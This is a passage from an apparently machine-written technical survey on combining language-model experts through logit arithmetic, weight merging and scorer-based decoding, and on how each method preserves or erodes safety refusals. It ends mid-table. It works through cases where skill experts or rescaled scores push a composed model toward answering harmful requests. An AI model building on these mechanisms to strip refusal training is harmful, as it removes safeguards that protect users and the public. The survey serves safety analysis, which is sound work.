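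The gains were small. On 5,000 competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. On 45 hard science questions, it rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, a difference of only three answers. The learned list mostly promoted formatting and signs that an answer was finishing, and it couldn't supply the reasoning.

A fixed list of logit adjustments is especially unsuitable for refusals, which should depend on the request. Suppose a model opens with a refusal on 20% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. If a developer adds 3 to the logit of the refusing token for every request, those rates rise to 83% and 51%. A proper safety module would raise that logit only after harmful requests.

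The theory reflects this. Cohen and colleagues prove that a fixed list improves the average reward by at least

(v/R)(1 − exp(−R/β)) − Rε√(T/8)

where R is the range of the reward, v its average variance under the unmodified model, T the number of tokens in a response, and ε the largest distance between the list and the ideal correction in any context. For a pass-or-fail reward, R is 1 and v is at most 0.25. With 512 tokens, the last term is 8ε, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if ε is below about 0.03. A correction that should be 3 in one context and 0 in another is far outside that limit.

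### How much refusal the small model has to give

The toxicity and truthfulness scores above don't measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. Mitchell and colleagues came closer to measuring this. They tuned one 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, mixed the two log-ratios in varying proportions, and had GPT-4 judge how many responses were harmful. Adding the mixture to a 70B base model instead of the 7B one gave more helpfulness for the same share of harmful responses. Their prompts also included ordinary requests, so we can't tell from a low share of harmful responses how often the model refused when it should have.

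The result also depends on which small model the developer chooses. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares officially released instruction-tuned models and finds that their refusal behaviour varies widely. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the requests in a benchmark of harmful requests. If its base model complied at a similar rate, the log-ratio between the two would add little refusal to a larger model, even if it made that model follow instructions well. A developer should therefore measure the small model's refusals before steering and the large model's afterwards. The same arithmetic can also transfer a loss of refusal from one model to another, and Fei and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk for nudging.

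In these experiments, the large model was an untuned base with no learned refusals, and only the small model had safety training. Developers more often want to add a skill to a model that already refuses. The log-ratio then comes from a skill expert, and adding it also carries over any drop in refusals during that expert's training. If safety training has raised a model's refusal rate to 83%, and the skill expert's log-ratio lowers the log-odds of refusing by 2, the combined model refuses 40% of the time.

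## Mathematics and coding experts combined by their probabilities

A developer who adds one skill this way will often want a second and a third, and each expert brings its own log-ratio. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, work out when several experts can act in one language model without disturbing each other. Their rule multiplies the base model's probability for each next token by every expert's ratio to the base, then rescales the results to sum to one:

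p(token) is proportional to p_base × (p₁/p_base) × (p₂/p_base) × …

This is Hamidieh and colleagues' rule with every log-ratio given a weight of one. With two experts it reduces to p₁ × p₂/p_base, which is the proxy-tuning formula with one expert in place of the large base model. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) gives the short derivation, which relies on the fact that adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities.

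### Two experts that edit different letters

Kumar and colleagues started with a task simple enough to check completely. They trained three tiny language models on random 16-character strings. The base model copies its input, one expert copies it but replaces every A with K, and the other replaces every M with B. The combined model made both replacements correctly on every unseen string they tried.

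To see why, suppose each model gives 98% probability to the letter it was trained to write and 1% to each of two others. Where the input has an A, the second expert copies it just as the base does, so its ratio is 1 for every letter and has no effect. The combined distribution is then the base times the first expert's ratio, which equals the first expert's distribution, so the combined model writes K 98% of the time.

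If both experts had learned to replace A, one with K and the other with B, neither ratio would drop out. K and B would get equal scores, so the composed model would choose each about half the time.

The theorem generalises the case without conflict. It assumes what Kumar and colleagues call factorised conditionals. For a given prompt, the output positions must divide into one block for each expert and one for the base. Each expert must fill its own block independently of the rest and have the same probabilities as the base elsewhere, and the base must fill all the blocks independently of one another. The composed model then fills each expert's block exactly as that expert would, and the remaining positions as the base would.

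The proof repeats the cancellation above at every position. At most one expert differs from the base at each position, so all the other ratios are 1. The remaining product is already a probability distribution and needs no rescaling. Combining token by token therefore gives the same result as combining whole responses, which also removes the look-ahead problem.

### Projective composition

The theorem's conclusion is a case of projective composition, which *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) defined for image generators. A composition is projective if the feature each model is responsible for has the same distribution in the combined outputs as in that model's own outputs. The paper's example combines a model trained on photographs of one dog with a model trained on oil paintings. Judging whether the result is correct requires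 first specifying what each model should control, which here is content for the dog model and style for the painting model.

For a safety expert, the feature could be whether a response is a refusal. A projective composition would then have exactly the safety expert's refusal rate, which is what it means for refusals to survive. But the definition doesn't guarantee that such a composition exists. If the safety expert refuses 98% of requests for malicious code and the coding expert writes working code for 90% of them, no model can match both rates.

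Bradley and colleagues also found that the choice of base matters a great deal. They combined image models that each draw one object at a fixed place. With an empty scene as the base, the composition could draw several objects at once, though it got worse as they added more. When the base was a model that draws one object at a random place, the composition failed entirely and often drew no objects. For example, an expert that draws only in the lower left leaves the rest of the image empty, while this base usually puts an object there, so the expert's ratio to the base also lowers the probability of objects elsewhere.

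A developer could make the same mistake with refusals. Suppose a chat model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time, and two skill experts refuse it 20% of the time, the same rate as the untuned model they were trained from. If the developer uses the chat model as both the base and the reference for the ratios, each ratio subtracts the chat model's refusal training, and the composed model refuses about 0.1% of the time. If the developer uses the untuned model as the reference instead, the skill experts don't affect refusals, and the rate stays at 98%.

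### Skills that take turns

Fixed blocks work for letter replacement, but not for a proof or a program, where the right moment to use a skill depends on what the model has already written. Kumar and colleagues give an example from trigonometry in which the base model does the algebra, one expert applies sin² + cos² = 1, and another applies sec² − tan² = 1. A problem may need both identities, with algebra in between.

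In their second theorem, each expert has an active stretch whose start and end can depend on the text so far. Each expert must match the base outside its stretch, and the stretches cannot overlap. The composed model then follows each expert during its stretch and the base elsewhere, by the same cancellation. If these conditions also hold for responses longer than those the experts were trained on, and each expert still performs its task at that length, the composed model also performs those tasks.

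The expert has to match the base model even on text it would never have written. Once the coding expert has written ten lines of a program, the mathematics expert must continue them with the same probabilities as the base model, although nothing in its training required this. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not fully hold in practice and that they don't explain why training would produce experts that satisfy them even approximately.

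A writing style affects every word, so it can't be confined to certain positions. A third theorem covers cases where the blocks appear only after an invertible transformation of the whole output. Its proof treats the token-by-token rule as equal to the product of whole-response probabilities. The two generally differ because the rescaling at each token depends on the text so far, and the theorem's assumptions don't rule this out. The result therefore holds for the product of whole-response probabilities, but not necessarily for the token-by-token rule that the model runs. This limits the theorem's use for refusal, which, like style, is a property of the whole response.

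### Gemma 2 with two experts

Kumar and colleagues then tried the rule on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with one expert for mathematics and one for coding. GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test whether generated programs run correctly. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Test | Base | Mathematics expert | Coding expert | Composed |
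|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.2 | 50.2 | 3.2 | 41.2 |
| MATH | 16.3 | 25.5 | 16.7 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 3.7 | 13.4 | 24.4 | 30.5 |
| MBPP+ | 33.9 | 32.8 | 38.1 | 39.4 |

The composed model kept about four-fifths of the mathematics expert's gain on GSM8K. It solved about 119 fewer of the 1,319 problems than that expert, a difference too large to be chance. It beat the coding expert by ten of 164 problems on HumanEval+ and five of 378 on MBPP+, but either gain could be chance.

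The coding expert caused that loss even though it scored exactly the same as the base model on GSM8K, so a developer who tested it alone would conclude that it had no effect on these problems. Its probabilities must have differed from the base model's, because otherwise its ratio would have been 1 throughout and the composed model would have scored 50.2, like the mathematics expert. **An expert can therefore have the same score as its base and still change what a composed model does.** The same could happen with a skill expert whose refusal rate looks unchanged.

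Quality fell sharply with more than two experts. The composed model often finished what looked like a complete program and then continued with gibberish. Kumar and colleagues think the experts disagreed about when to end the response, which left enough probability on other tokens for the text to continue.

The rule can also amplify small changes that the experts share. Suppose the base gives a stray token a probability of 1 in 100,000 and each expert gives it 1 in 1,000, while all of them give a sensible token 90%. If we ignore every other token, combining two experts gives the stray token a probability of about 10%, and combining three gives it about 92%.

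### When refusals survive

Kumar and colleagues didn't measure safety, but their theorem gives a condition under which it survives composition. Suppose either the base or one expert has had safety training and refuses harmful requests. If every skill expert assigns the same probabilities as its reference on those requests, all the skill ratios are 1 and the composed model responds exactly as the safety-trained part would. Its refusal rate and the harm in the responses it doesn't refuse therefore stay the same.

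The theorem doesn't allow two experts to be active at once, and this condition is hardest to meet when a harmful request also calls for the skill. A request for malicious code is a coding task, so the coding expert has learned to act where the safety expert should refuse. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a medical model that answers questions about abusing drugs when they are phrased as clinical queries.

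Experts often depart from their reference even when their training data are harmless. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning on benign data alone can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. *SoSBench* (2025), which tests models on harmful scientific requests, found that six models specialised in scientific fields were no safer than general ones. It attributes this partly to specialist training weakening their existing safety training.

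Developers can try to enforce the match during training. In *Guardrails in Logit Space*, Bach and Tran (2026) constrain the logits of tokens that typically appear in refusals while they fine-tune a model on something else. They report safety comparable to the best existing methods, with little loss of skill. But constraining those logits alone may not be enough for composition, because the chance of refusing also depends on the logits of the alternative tokens. If the logit of "I" stays fixed while the logit of "Sure" rises by 2, the log-odds of refusing fall by 2.

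### A bound for one token

When the match is only approximate, we can limit the damage for a single token. Suppose the response begins with either a refusing token R or a complying token C. The log-odds of refusing are the logarithm of R's probability divided by C's. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the rescaling, so

composed log-odds = safety-trained part's log-odds + the sum over skill experts of [log-ratio of R − log-ratio of C]

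An expert's spread is its largest log-ratio over all tokens minus its smallest. Each bracket lies between minus the expert's spread and plus the spread, so **the log-odds of refusing shift by at most the sum of the spreads.** The bound also holds when many tokens can open a refusal and many can open an answer. The experts together multiply each token's probability by a factor between the exponential of their summed smallest log-ratios and the exponential of their summed largest, so the odds between any two groups of tokens change by at most a factor of the larger exponential divided by the smaller.

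If every expert matches its reference, all the spreads are zero and we recover the theorem. Otherwise the bound can be very loose, because a vocabulary has many thousands of tokens and the most extreme log-ratio may belong to a token unrelated to refusal. The bracketed differences are more informative, and a developer can read them directly from the models.

Suppose a base model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.98, so its log-odds of refusal are 3.89. Each skill expert lowers those log-odds by 2.

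| Skill experts added | Log-odds of refusing | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 0.98 |
| One | 1.89 | 0.87 |
| Two | −0.11 | 0.47 |
| Three | −2.11 | 0.11 |

If the developer requires a refusal rate of at least 85%, the model passes with either expert added alone but falls far below that rate with both. Always choosing the most likely token, as Kumar and colleagues do, makes the model refuse every time with either expert alone but never with both.

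A model's average refusal rate isn't enough to predict how far the experts will lower it. Suppose a second model also has an average refusal rate of 98%, but it almost always refuses 98% of harmful requests (log-odds of 10) and almost always answers the other 2%. Two experts that each lower its log-odds of refusal by 2 would leave its refusal rate at 97.8%, compared with 47% for the first model.

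Counting refusals also requires many prompts to detect small shifts. To keep the refusal rate of the base model in the table above 90%, the total shift must stay below 1.69, so ten experts could each contribute up to 0.17. A shift of 0.17 lowers an expert's own refusal rate from 98% to 97.6%, and detecting that difference reliably would take more than ten thousand test prompts. Comparing the probabilities before and after on a set of harmful prompts would detect the shift with far fewer prompts.

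### How large the shifts are in practice

A shift of 2 in log-odds is plausible, at least for an expert trained on harmful data. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned five models on harmful code and estimated how likely each was to open with a refusal. The probability fell from between 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07. These ranges imply that each model's log-odds fell by between 2.7 and 5.9. With the paper's proposed defence, the probability was between 0.34 and 0.77.

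Harmless training probably causes smaller shifts. *GradShield* (2026) measures safety by the first token, treating "I" as the start of a refusal and "Sure" as the start of an answer. This score fell considerably when the researchers fine-tuned on a harmful example, but stayed fairly stable when they used a harmless one. Even small shifts may matter when ten experts are combined, since the shifts add up.

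The first token doesn't fully determine whether a model refuses, however. Chawla and colleagues blended a small safety-trained model's next-token probabilities into those of Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, and had a judge model pick the safest of three drafts. Blending only the first token raised refusals on one set of harmful requests from 17.5% to 30.4%, and blending the first three raised them to 92.7%. DeepSeek-Math, a mathematics model, needed more blending. After six blended tokens, it would open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway, so they had to blend the first 20.

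The bound applies at each of these tokens, so the log-probability of a particular refusal can change by as much as the sum of the spreads at all its tokens.

### Evidence on safety under this rule

The closest measurement of safety uses the same arithmetic to add a safety expert to a model with no safety training. Chawla and colleagues ran proxy-tuning on Qwen3-8B-Base as a comparison for their own method. The share of safe responses rose by 1.8 to 13 points on six sets of harmful prompts, and over-refusal rose by about 11 points on a seventh set. Some of the safety gains were small because the base model already did well, with 95.6% of its responses judged safe on one set. A safety log-ratio can therefore add some safety, but the experiment did not test whether that safety would survive the addition of skill experts.

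The models for that experiment already exist. For *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the two Gemma experts as part of a set covering mathematics, coding, safety and two other areas for each of eight base models, and specified tests of refusal and over-refusal. A developer could combine the safety expert with the mathematics expert, then with the coding expert, then with both, and compare the refusals with the bound. In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), a model made by merging the weights of Gemma 2 2B mathematics and coding experts refused 81% of one set of harmful requests, but there are no figures for either expert alone for comparison.

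Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) did test the safety of a variant of the rule, in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. The variant raises each expert's probability to the power of a weight, with the weights adding up to one. They combined three models, one tuned for safety, one for coding and one for general user preferences. The best weights brought toxic output on ToxiGen close to zero and improved coding, arithmetic and reasoning scores by a relative 8% to 33%. But the researchers measured toxicity rather than refusals, and chose those weights after trying several.

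For a single choice between refusing and answering, this variant is safer than adding log-ratios at full strength. The composed log-odds are a weighted average of the experts' log-odds, so if no weight is negative, the composed model can't refuse less often than its least cautious expert. Two experts that each refuse 87% of the time also refuse 87% of the time when combined, whereas the full-strength rule gave 47%. But averaging can dilute a safety expert's caution, as it did with the robot arm's scores. With equal weights, a safety expert that refuses 98% of the time and a coding expert that refuses 20% of the time combine to refuse 78% of the time.

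### Rules that protect the refusal

A developer could also move the decision to refuse outside the product. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) analyses systems in which a classifier labels each request, and a harmful label forces a refusal with probability one. No expert's log-ratio can then outweigh the refusal. This protection depends on the classifier's accuracy, because a harmful request that it labels safe still goes to the composed model.

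Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, present an algorithm that compares the probabilities several models give to an output, then either releases the output or abstains. They prove that its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which ones those are. The safe models have to overlap in the outputs they are likely to produce, because otherwise the algorithm abstains too often to be useful. Kumar and colleagues' rule, by contrast, always produces an answer, even when the experts disagree.

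*DLLG* (2026) instead trains a gate that sets the weight of each expert's logits at each token. The gate learns from whether each expert's whole response was correct. If correctness covered only the mathematics or code, this training would not teach the gate to favor the safety expert when a request is harmful, so the training data would need to include refusals.

### When adding weights equals adding outputs

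All these methods run every expert at every token. Task arithmetic avoids that cost by applying the same formula to the weights:

merged weights = base weights + the sum over experts of (expert's weights − base weights)

Kumar and colleagues point out that adding task vectors and adding log-ratios are equivalent for a linear model, whose outputs are weighted sums of its inputs. Changing a weight changes each output in proportion, whatever the other weights are. If two experts each lower the log-odds of refusing by 2, adding both task vectors lowers them by 4, as adding the log-ratios would. Kumar and colleagues also assume that each expert changes different outputs. The equivalence doesn't need this assumption, but it lets each expert keep control of its own outputs.

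A deep network multiplies weights from one layer by weights from the next, so the effect of one change depends on the others. Suppose, for example, that the log-odds of refusing are the product of two weights, both 2 in the base model. The log-odds are then 4, and the model refuses 98% of the time.

| Change to the two weights | Adding outputs | Adding weights |
|---|---|---|
| One expert lowers the first to 1, the other lowers the second to 1 | 0 (refuses 50%) | 1 (refuses 73%) |
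| One expert lowers the first to 1, the other raises the second to 3 | 4 (refuses 98%) | 3 (refuses 95%) |

The difference is a cross-term, the product of the two changes. It helps in the first row and hurts in the second, and it can't be detected from the experts' individual refusal rates. The cross-term shrinks quickly as the changes get smaller. If each expert lowered its weight by 0.1 instead of 1, each would lower the log-odds by 0.2 and the cross-term would be 0.01. This fits a finding in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) that interference between task vectors in an image model was smallest close to the starting weights.

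The same work identifies weight disentanglement as the property that task arithmetic needs, meaning that each task vector changes the model only on inputs from its own task. If this holds and harmful requests fall outside every skill's task, the merged model responds to them as the base model would. This is the same condition for refusals to survive as before, but it now applies to the merged weights, so testing each expert alone can't confirm it.

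One way to get closer to this property is to replace the network with an approximation around the starting weights that is linear in the weights, so that adding weights is the same as adding outputs. These linearised models interfered less with one another, but ordinary networks still performed better after merging because they were so much better at individual tasks. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that fine-tuning the approximation, rather than converting a finished expert, recovers a good part of the lost accuracy. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a training penalty that discourages each task vector from affecting other tasks. Both approaches have to start before the expert is trained, so neither helps a developer who has downloaded finished experts.

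Merging weights may achieve less than combining outputs, even without harmful cross-terms. Shi and colleagues prove that, with the usual penalty for departing from a reference model, sometimes no weighted average of the experts' weights produces the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards. A developer who has measured each expert's log-ratios on harmful requests can use them to predict the first-token refusals of a model that combines outputs. If the developer merges the weights instead, the cross-terms can make that prediction wrong in either direction, so the merged model needs its own refusal test.

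## Separate scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

Most of the language-model methods so far let every expert change the probability of each token. A developer can instead freeze one model, so that it gets no further training, and have it write several candidate continuations. Separately trained scorers then grade the candidates for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness, and a fixed rule picks one. The scorers write nothing, so a safety scorer can't make the system refuse unless one of the candidates is a refusal.

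An earlier step in this direction was multi-objective decoding, the weighted product of experts by Shi and colleagues from the last section. They derive it from the problem of finding the most probable response, under the reference model, among those whose weighted sum of rewards clears a threshold. Because the threshold applies only to the sum, a harmful response can clear it by being very helpful. The results depend heavily on the weights. Moving from equal weights on their coding, safety and general-preference models to three-quarters of the weight on the coding model raised the share of coding problems solved from 22% to 45%, but also raised the share of toxic outputs on ToxiGen from 0.01% to 0.58%.

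Shi and colleagues also bound how much the combination can lose when its experts are imperfect. Suppose each expert's log-probability for every response is within L of the ideal expert's, and the experts' Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model is at most C. Like the Rényi divergence, the KL divergence is zero when two distributions agree. The combination then loses at most 2e^C × L. With L at 0.1, this bound is 0.54 when C is 1 but 4.0 when C is 3, so it is informative only for experts that stayed near their reference.

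### How Swiss-Knife picks a continuation

Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, move the choice from tokens to whole steps of a response. A small model called the drafter (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct) writes seven candidates for the next step. Three scorers grade them, one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each scorer is a 7B model plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights that preference training has tuned for one objective. Its score for a candidate is

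β × the average over tokens of log(probability with the adapter / probability without it)

This is the log-ratio from the earlier sections, but here it grades text that another model wrote. Each scorer also gives an uncertainty, which is higher when the scorer's most likely tokens have lower probabilities. The system then works in four stages:

1. For each scorer, it subtracts the mean of the seven scores and divides by their standard deviation.
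2. It multiplies each scorer's results by that objective's weight and adds them up.
3. It runs a five-round tournament that pairs candidates with similar ratings. A candidate's chance of winning depends on the difference in scores divided by the pair's combined uncertainty. Half of that difference comes from the three scorers and half from how probable the drafter considers the text. Ratings change after each match as they do in chess.
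4. It draws one candidate at random, favouring those with high ratings, high scores and low uncertainty.

The last stage is quite random because it samples at a temperature of 8. If the seven candidates' scores are evenly spaced, their ratings follow the same pattern, and their uncertainties are equal, the system picks the best candidate only about 23% of the time and the worst about 8%.

Karmakar and colleagues soften the choice because, if a system always takes the top-scored candidate, a tiny scoring error can reverse its choice between two near-equals. They prove that under a softened rule, the selection probabilities change by at most a constant times the error. But for the same reason, a low harmlessness score can't reliably keep a candidate out.

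### A higher balanced score, and slightly less safety

The system answered 120 prompts, 40 for each objective, at each of seven weight settings. A 32B model judged all 840 responses. Safety is one minus the average of the toxicity and harmfulness ratings, and refusals don't count toward it directly. The balanced score is the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty, so a single low score pulls it down sharply.

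| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Frozen 7B model alone | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best-of-N (keep the top-scored of seven responses) | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Rewarded Soups (average the adapters' weights) | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS (add a reward to each token's logit) | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
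| Multi-objective decoding | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

Swiss-Knife leads on the balanced score because of its quality and honesty, but its safety is slightly below the frozen model's. This difference barely affects the balanced score. With the same quality and honesty, Swiss-Knife's safety could have fallen to 0.79 before it lost its lead over the frozen model. The comparison also doesn't test the drafter alone. The drafter is already tuned to follow instructions, so we can't tell how much of the quality gain comes from the scorers.

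A better test of whether safety survived is to compare the system with its own safety-trained part. When all the weight is on harmlessness, Rewarded Soups in effect generates the response with the harmlessness adapter, and it scored 0.998 on safety. Swiss-Knife scored 0.973 with the same weights, which is more than ten times as much judged harm. The adapter's responses were poor, scoring 0.408 on quality, and Karmakar and colleagues describe this setting as one that refuses everything. Even so, much of the adapter's caution was lost when it could only score the drafter's text.

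Across harmful and harmless requests combined, Swiss-Knife refused 27.5% of prompts, the frozen model 29.9% and multi-objective decoding 66.6%. Swiss-Knife gave about 20 fewer refusals than the frozen model. If the whole drop was on the harmlessness prompts, the refusal rate there fell by about 7 points, but if it was all on other prompts, the system just became less over-cautious. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the random draw sometimes lets through mildly harmful text when the system should have deflected.

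In a separate test on 125 harmlessness prompts, the softened tournament itself reduced toxicity compared with a version in which the higher-scored candidate always won its match. The average toxicity rating fell from 0.089 to 0.047, and the number of highly toxic responses fell from nine to four. Part of this reduction may reflect evasive answers to harmless prompts.

Developers can swap a scorer in 0.05 milliseconds, but scoring slowed generation to 2.1 tokens a second, compared with 24.5 for the frozen model.

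### Scores have no common unit

The weighted sum has the same form as the averaged Q-function that controlled the robot arm, and the same weakness when one module's rewards are on a larger scale. Preference training doesn't fix a scorer's scale or offset, because multiplying all its scores by ten or adding five to each doesn't change how it ranks any pair of responses. Scorers can therefore have different scales, so equal weights don't give them equal influence.

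Suppose someone makes a dangerous request and the drafter produces three candidates. The table shows each candidate's total score with equal weights, first using the scores as given, then after dividing every harmlessness score by ten, and finally after normalising each scorer as Swiss-Knife does.

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum | Sum, harmlessness ÷ 10 | Normalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
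| Refusal | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | −0.63 |
| Safe advice | 2 | 4 | **6** | 2.4 | **0.97** |
| Dangerous instructions | 3 | 0 | 3 | **3.0** | −0.35 |

Changing the unit makes the dangerous instructions win, even though the harmlessness scorer's relative ratings of the candidates are the same. Normalising removes the problem, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale and subtracting the mean cancels any offset. Karmakar and colleagues prove this in general. A scorer's influence is its weight times the standard deviation of its scores, so normalising, which sets that standard deviation to 1, leaves only the weight.

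Their own scorers had typical standard deviations of 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. Without normalisation, the honesty scorer would have had about 9% of the influence at equal weights instead of a third. When they turned normalisation off, the honesty rating fell by 0.25 and quality by 0.20, while safety barely changed. The scorers' different scales caused only part of this damage, because the same change also made the tournament ratings outweigh the scores by a factor of about 500 in the final draw. Safety held up in this test because the harmlessness scorer happened to have the widest spread, and it would have had little influence if its spread had been as narrow as the honesty scorer's.

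### What normalisation can't repair

Normalising within a batch of candidates discards how harmful they are in absolute terms. Harmlessness scores of 4, 4 and 0 become 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, and so do scores of 4, 4 and 3.99. A trivial difference between three harmless candidates then counts as much as the difference between safe advice and dangerous instructions. If every candidate in the batch is dangerous, the least dangerous still gets a good score.

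The result also depends on candidates that have no chance of winning. Suppose the drafter adds a fourth candidate that is useless and far more harmful, with helpfulness 0 and harmlessness −10. This widens the spread of the harmlessness scores, so rescaling shrinks the harmlessness gap between the other candidates. The dangerous instructions now win by 1.43 to 1.36.

A well-defined weight doesn't guarantee much control either. Moving all of Swiss-Knife's weight from helpfulness to harmlessness raised safety only from 0.955 to 0.973. Putting all of it on honesty gave a lower honesty rating than two of the mixed settings. Karmakar and colleagues think the system can reach only a small range of results once all the scorers contribute, and the random final draw probably narrows it further. Weights can be just as unreliable in training. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, trained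 agents to fish and gather wood with weights from 0.1 to 0.9 on each reward, and one reward dominated the results.

Some candidates can't get the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. If three candidates score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.4, 1.4) on two objectives and the weights add up to one, the balanced candidate's sum is always 1.4, while at least one of the others gets 1.5 or more. Normalisation doesn't change this.

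### Protecting the lowest score

A worst-case rule would choose the balanced candidate, because its lowest score is the highest of the three. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, apply this idea to text. For each objective, they train a value function that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response, assuming that the reference model will write the rest. At each step, they look for the policy that maximises

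the minimum over weights w of [λ × the weighted sum of expected values] − KL(policy, reference model)

The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the minimum is the value of the worst-performing objective. At the solution, every objective with a positive weight has the same expected value, and any objective with zero weight has a higher one. A large λ puts most of the weight on one objective, while a small λ makes the weights nearly equal.

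The reference model (Gemma 2 2B) generates 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each. The method computes the weights from the candidates' values and keeps the block with the highest weighted value, which takes about 4.5% longer than using fixed weights. On a set of prompts that tests helpfulness and harmlessness, the lower of the two average rewards was 1.27 for the worst-case rule and 1.12 for equal weights. The difference was smaller when GPT-4o judged the responses. Measured by each response's lower score, the worst-case rule beat the reference model on 59.1% of 1,024 prompts and equal weighting beat it on 57.6%, a gap that could be chance.

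The worst-case rule helps safety when safety is the lowest score. In a test with five objectives, equal weighting sacrificed safety to improve the others, and the worst-case rule raised it. But a refusal's lowest score is usually helpfulness, so the rule can favor a less safe answer. If a refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, and partly dangerous instructions score 1 for both, the worst-case rule favors the instructions, while a plain sum favors the refusal. One of Son and colleagues' printed examples shows a mild form of this trade-off. When the model was asked about the ugliest part of its body, its answer scored 1.15 for helpfulness instead of −0.35, but its harmlessness fell from 1.88 to 1.41.

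Developers who want safety to take priority can instead set a minimum harmlessness score. The system discards every candidate below it, then picks the most helpful of the rest. As with the drone's safety filter, a high score on the task can't make up for harm. Karmakar and colleagues suggest adding such a threshold before the final draw but didn't test it.

Worst-case rules and thresholds still depend on the scorers' units. The next table shows which of the three responses from the earlier example wins, the refusal, the safe advice or the dangerous instructions.

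| Rule | Original scores | Harmlessness ÷ 10 | Harmlessness + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Safe advice | Dangerous instructions | Safe advice |
| Normalised sum | Safe advice | Safe advice | Safe advice |
| Highest worst score | Safe advice | Safe advice | Dangerous instructions |
| Harmlessness of at least 3, then most helpful | Safe advice | No candidate passes | Dangerous instructions |

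Adding a constant to one of the scores for every candidate never changes which candidate has the highest sum, but it can change which of a candidate's two scores is lower, or push a dangerous candidate above a threshold. Son and colleagues address this in their five-objective test by normalising scores with the mean and standard deviation of the training data rather than of the current candidates. This also preserves absolute levels, so a batch of dangerous candidates scores badly as a whole. A threshold needs a fixed scale like this and a fallback, such as a standard refusal, for when no candidate passes.

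More candidates also give the scorer used for a threshold more chances to make a mistake. Suppose all seven candidates are dangerous and the scorer wrongly passes 1% of dangerous text. If its errors are independent, at least one candidate passes 6.8% of the time, and the system then has to choose a dangerous one. Son and colleagues may have seen this effect when they selected whole responses by a harmlessness reward alone. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 52.7% with four candidates to 51.1% with sixteen. They attribute the fall to exploitation of flaws in the reward model, though a change this small could be chance.

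### Collab's bound on lost reward

A developer can also choose one target reward and switch between whole models to pursue it, instead of combining several scores. *Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) does this at every token. Each model proposes ten tokens. For each token, the method estimates the target reward if the model that proposed it were to write the rest of the response, then subtracts a penalty for that model's distance from the reference model. It selects the token with the highest result. This is close to generalised policy improvement, with language models as the stored policies.

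Their theorem limits how much target reward the method loses compared with the best policy for that reward:

loss ≤ the smallest over models j of [δ_j + α × KL(π_j, π_ref)] + β × KL(ρ*, ρ_ref)

- **δ_j** is the largest difference, over all possible completions, between the target reward and the reward that model j's training optimised.
- **α × KL(π_j, π_ref)** measures how far model j's next-token probabilities are from the reference model's, and α is the weight of the penalty.
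- **β × KL(ρ*, ρ_ref)** measures how far the best policy's whole responses are from the reference model's. It is the same whichever model the method uses.

The loss is therefore small if one of the models was trained for nearly the right reward and both that model and the best policy stay close to the reference. Two steps of the proof each contribute a δ_j, so as written it supports 2δ_j rather than δ_j. The units problem also applies here, because adding a constant to a model's reward changes δ_j without changing the model's behaviour. The limit is tightest with the constant that brings the two rewards closest together.

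The theorem covers refusal only if the target reward does. If the target measures only helpfulness, the best policy may answer every dangerous request, and the bound limits how far the combined system falls short of that policy. A developer could choose a target that gives 1 for refusing a harmful request and 0 for answering it, so that the loss is a drop in the probability of refusing. But δ_j depends on the completion where the target reward and module j's reward differ most, however unlikely that completion is. If they differ by 1 on a single completion, the limit is at least 1, which allows the probability of refusing to fall from 1 to 0. Chakraborty and colleagues measured reward, diversity, coherence and GPT-4's preferences, but not refusals.

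### Guiding towards one objective

A simpler option is to guide the text with one scorer at a time and measure the effect on the other objectives. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, using scorers that grade each step of an unfinished answer. They report that guidance raised the chosen objective and left the others close to their original levels, but their figures are more mixed.

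| Task and guidance | Chosen objective | Other objectives |
|---|---|---|
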